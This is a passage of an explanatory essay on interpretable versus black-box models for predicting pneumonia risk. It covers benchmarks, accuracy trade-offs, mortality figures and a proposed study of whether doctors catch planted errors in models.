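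Jo and colleagues also propose measuring complexity across model families by the smallest number of parameters needed to make a prediction. They count past cases for nearest neighbours, features for a linear support vector machine, support vectors for a Gaussian one, and connections for a neural network. By this count, the pneumonia project's nearest-neighbour model, with 9,847 past cases, was many times more complex than its neural network. That ranking reflects the work of calculating a prediction by hand, not how easily a doctor could look up the nearest cases that determined it.

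The largest recent comparison covers only models that its researchers class as interpretable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested nine methods on 137 data sets for predicting a quantity and seven methods on 79 for choosing between two classes. Explainable boosting machines, a later version of the GA2M, came first in both groups. They had a clear lead in predicting quantities, where an additive model built from neural networks was in the second tier and nearest neighbours varied widely, doing especially badly with many features and few cases. Their lead was slight in choosing between classes, where naive Bayes did poorly on most data sets and the other methods, including nearest neighbours, were hard to tell apart.

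The choice among transparent models can therefore matter a great deal, even when all of them are easy to read. But the benchmark didn't include an ordinary neural network or support vector machine, so it can't be used to measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing a transparent model. In the benchmark, an algorithm that searches for the best small decision tree took about 100 times as long to train as the usual method, and its trees were smaller but slightly less accurate.

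How much accuracy a transparent model loses also depends on what "accuracy" means. Ambrosino and colleagues trained rule sets with different penalties for labelling as low-risk a patient who then died. With no extra penalty, the rules classified 90% of patients correctly, but they labelled 422 of the 451 patients who died as low-risk. When such an error counted 30 times as much as the opposite one, the rules classified only 45% of patients correctly. But these rules were far more useful, because only 15 of the 1,521 patients they labelled low-risk died, which was the 1% rate that the project's doctors wanted.

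Small differences can matter too. Cooper and colleagues repeated their experiment on new random splits of the data and looked at the 30% of patients each model ranked safest. Of these patients, 0.9% died in the network's group and 1.5% in the nearest-neighbour model's. American hospitals admitted over 900,000 pneumonia patients in 1987, so a gap of 0.6 points among the safest 30% would be about 1,600 patients a year. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, 2005) argues for seeking models with the highest possible predictive performance. That argument is strong if the test data resemble the patients the model will be used on, but this was in doubt for patients treated at home.

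Rudin's argument is also weaker for images and language. It works best when each input already has a meaning, as age and blood pressure do. A curve for one pixel would be useless, because the same pixel may show a rib in one X-ray and a lung in the next. Designers could first turn the image into named measurements, but these may leave out details that a network could use from the pixels. Designers can also make networks for images and language easier to interpret, but ProtoPNet, which Rudin helped to design, was sensitive to image compression, and the weight-sparse language models need far more computation than ordinary ones.

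### How many errors go unnoticed

In a talk, Caruana (2017) imagined a model that was trained on a million patients and had an AUC of 0.95, and said it would not be safe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it. The pneumonia case is a good reason to want such a check, but it doesn't show how often the check works. Records like these include only the errors that somebody noticed and published, so they don't show how many errors in readable models reviewers missed.

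The pneumonia project suggests that reviewers miss some suspicious patterns. Its rules and logistic regression were readable, yet no one noticed the patterns for lung disease and chest pain until the later analysis. We don't know whether reviewers overlooked them in the earlier models or whether they became visible only in the new one.

Reviewers might also see an error where there is none, and change a correct curve because they trusted the first plausible explanation. The GA2M's curve for age jumps at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may explain the first jump. They suggest that the second may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or may be an artefact, and recommend training on another sample to see whether it persists.

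To estimate how often explanations fail to reveal errors, researchers could plant known errors in hospital records and train several kinds of model on them. Doctors would then look for the errors without knowing how many there were. Some groups would have readable models, others networks with heat maps or similar cases, and a comparison group only test results from another hospital. The planted errors would need to be as hard to recognise as the asthma pattern, which looked wrong only to people who already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.
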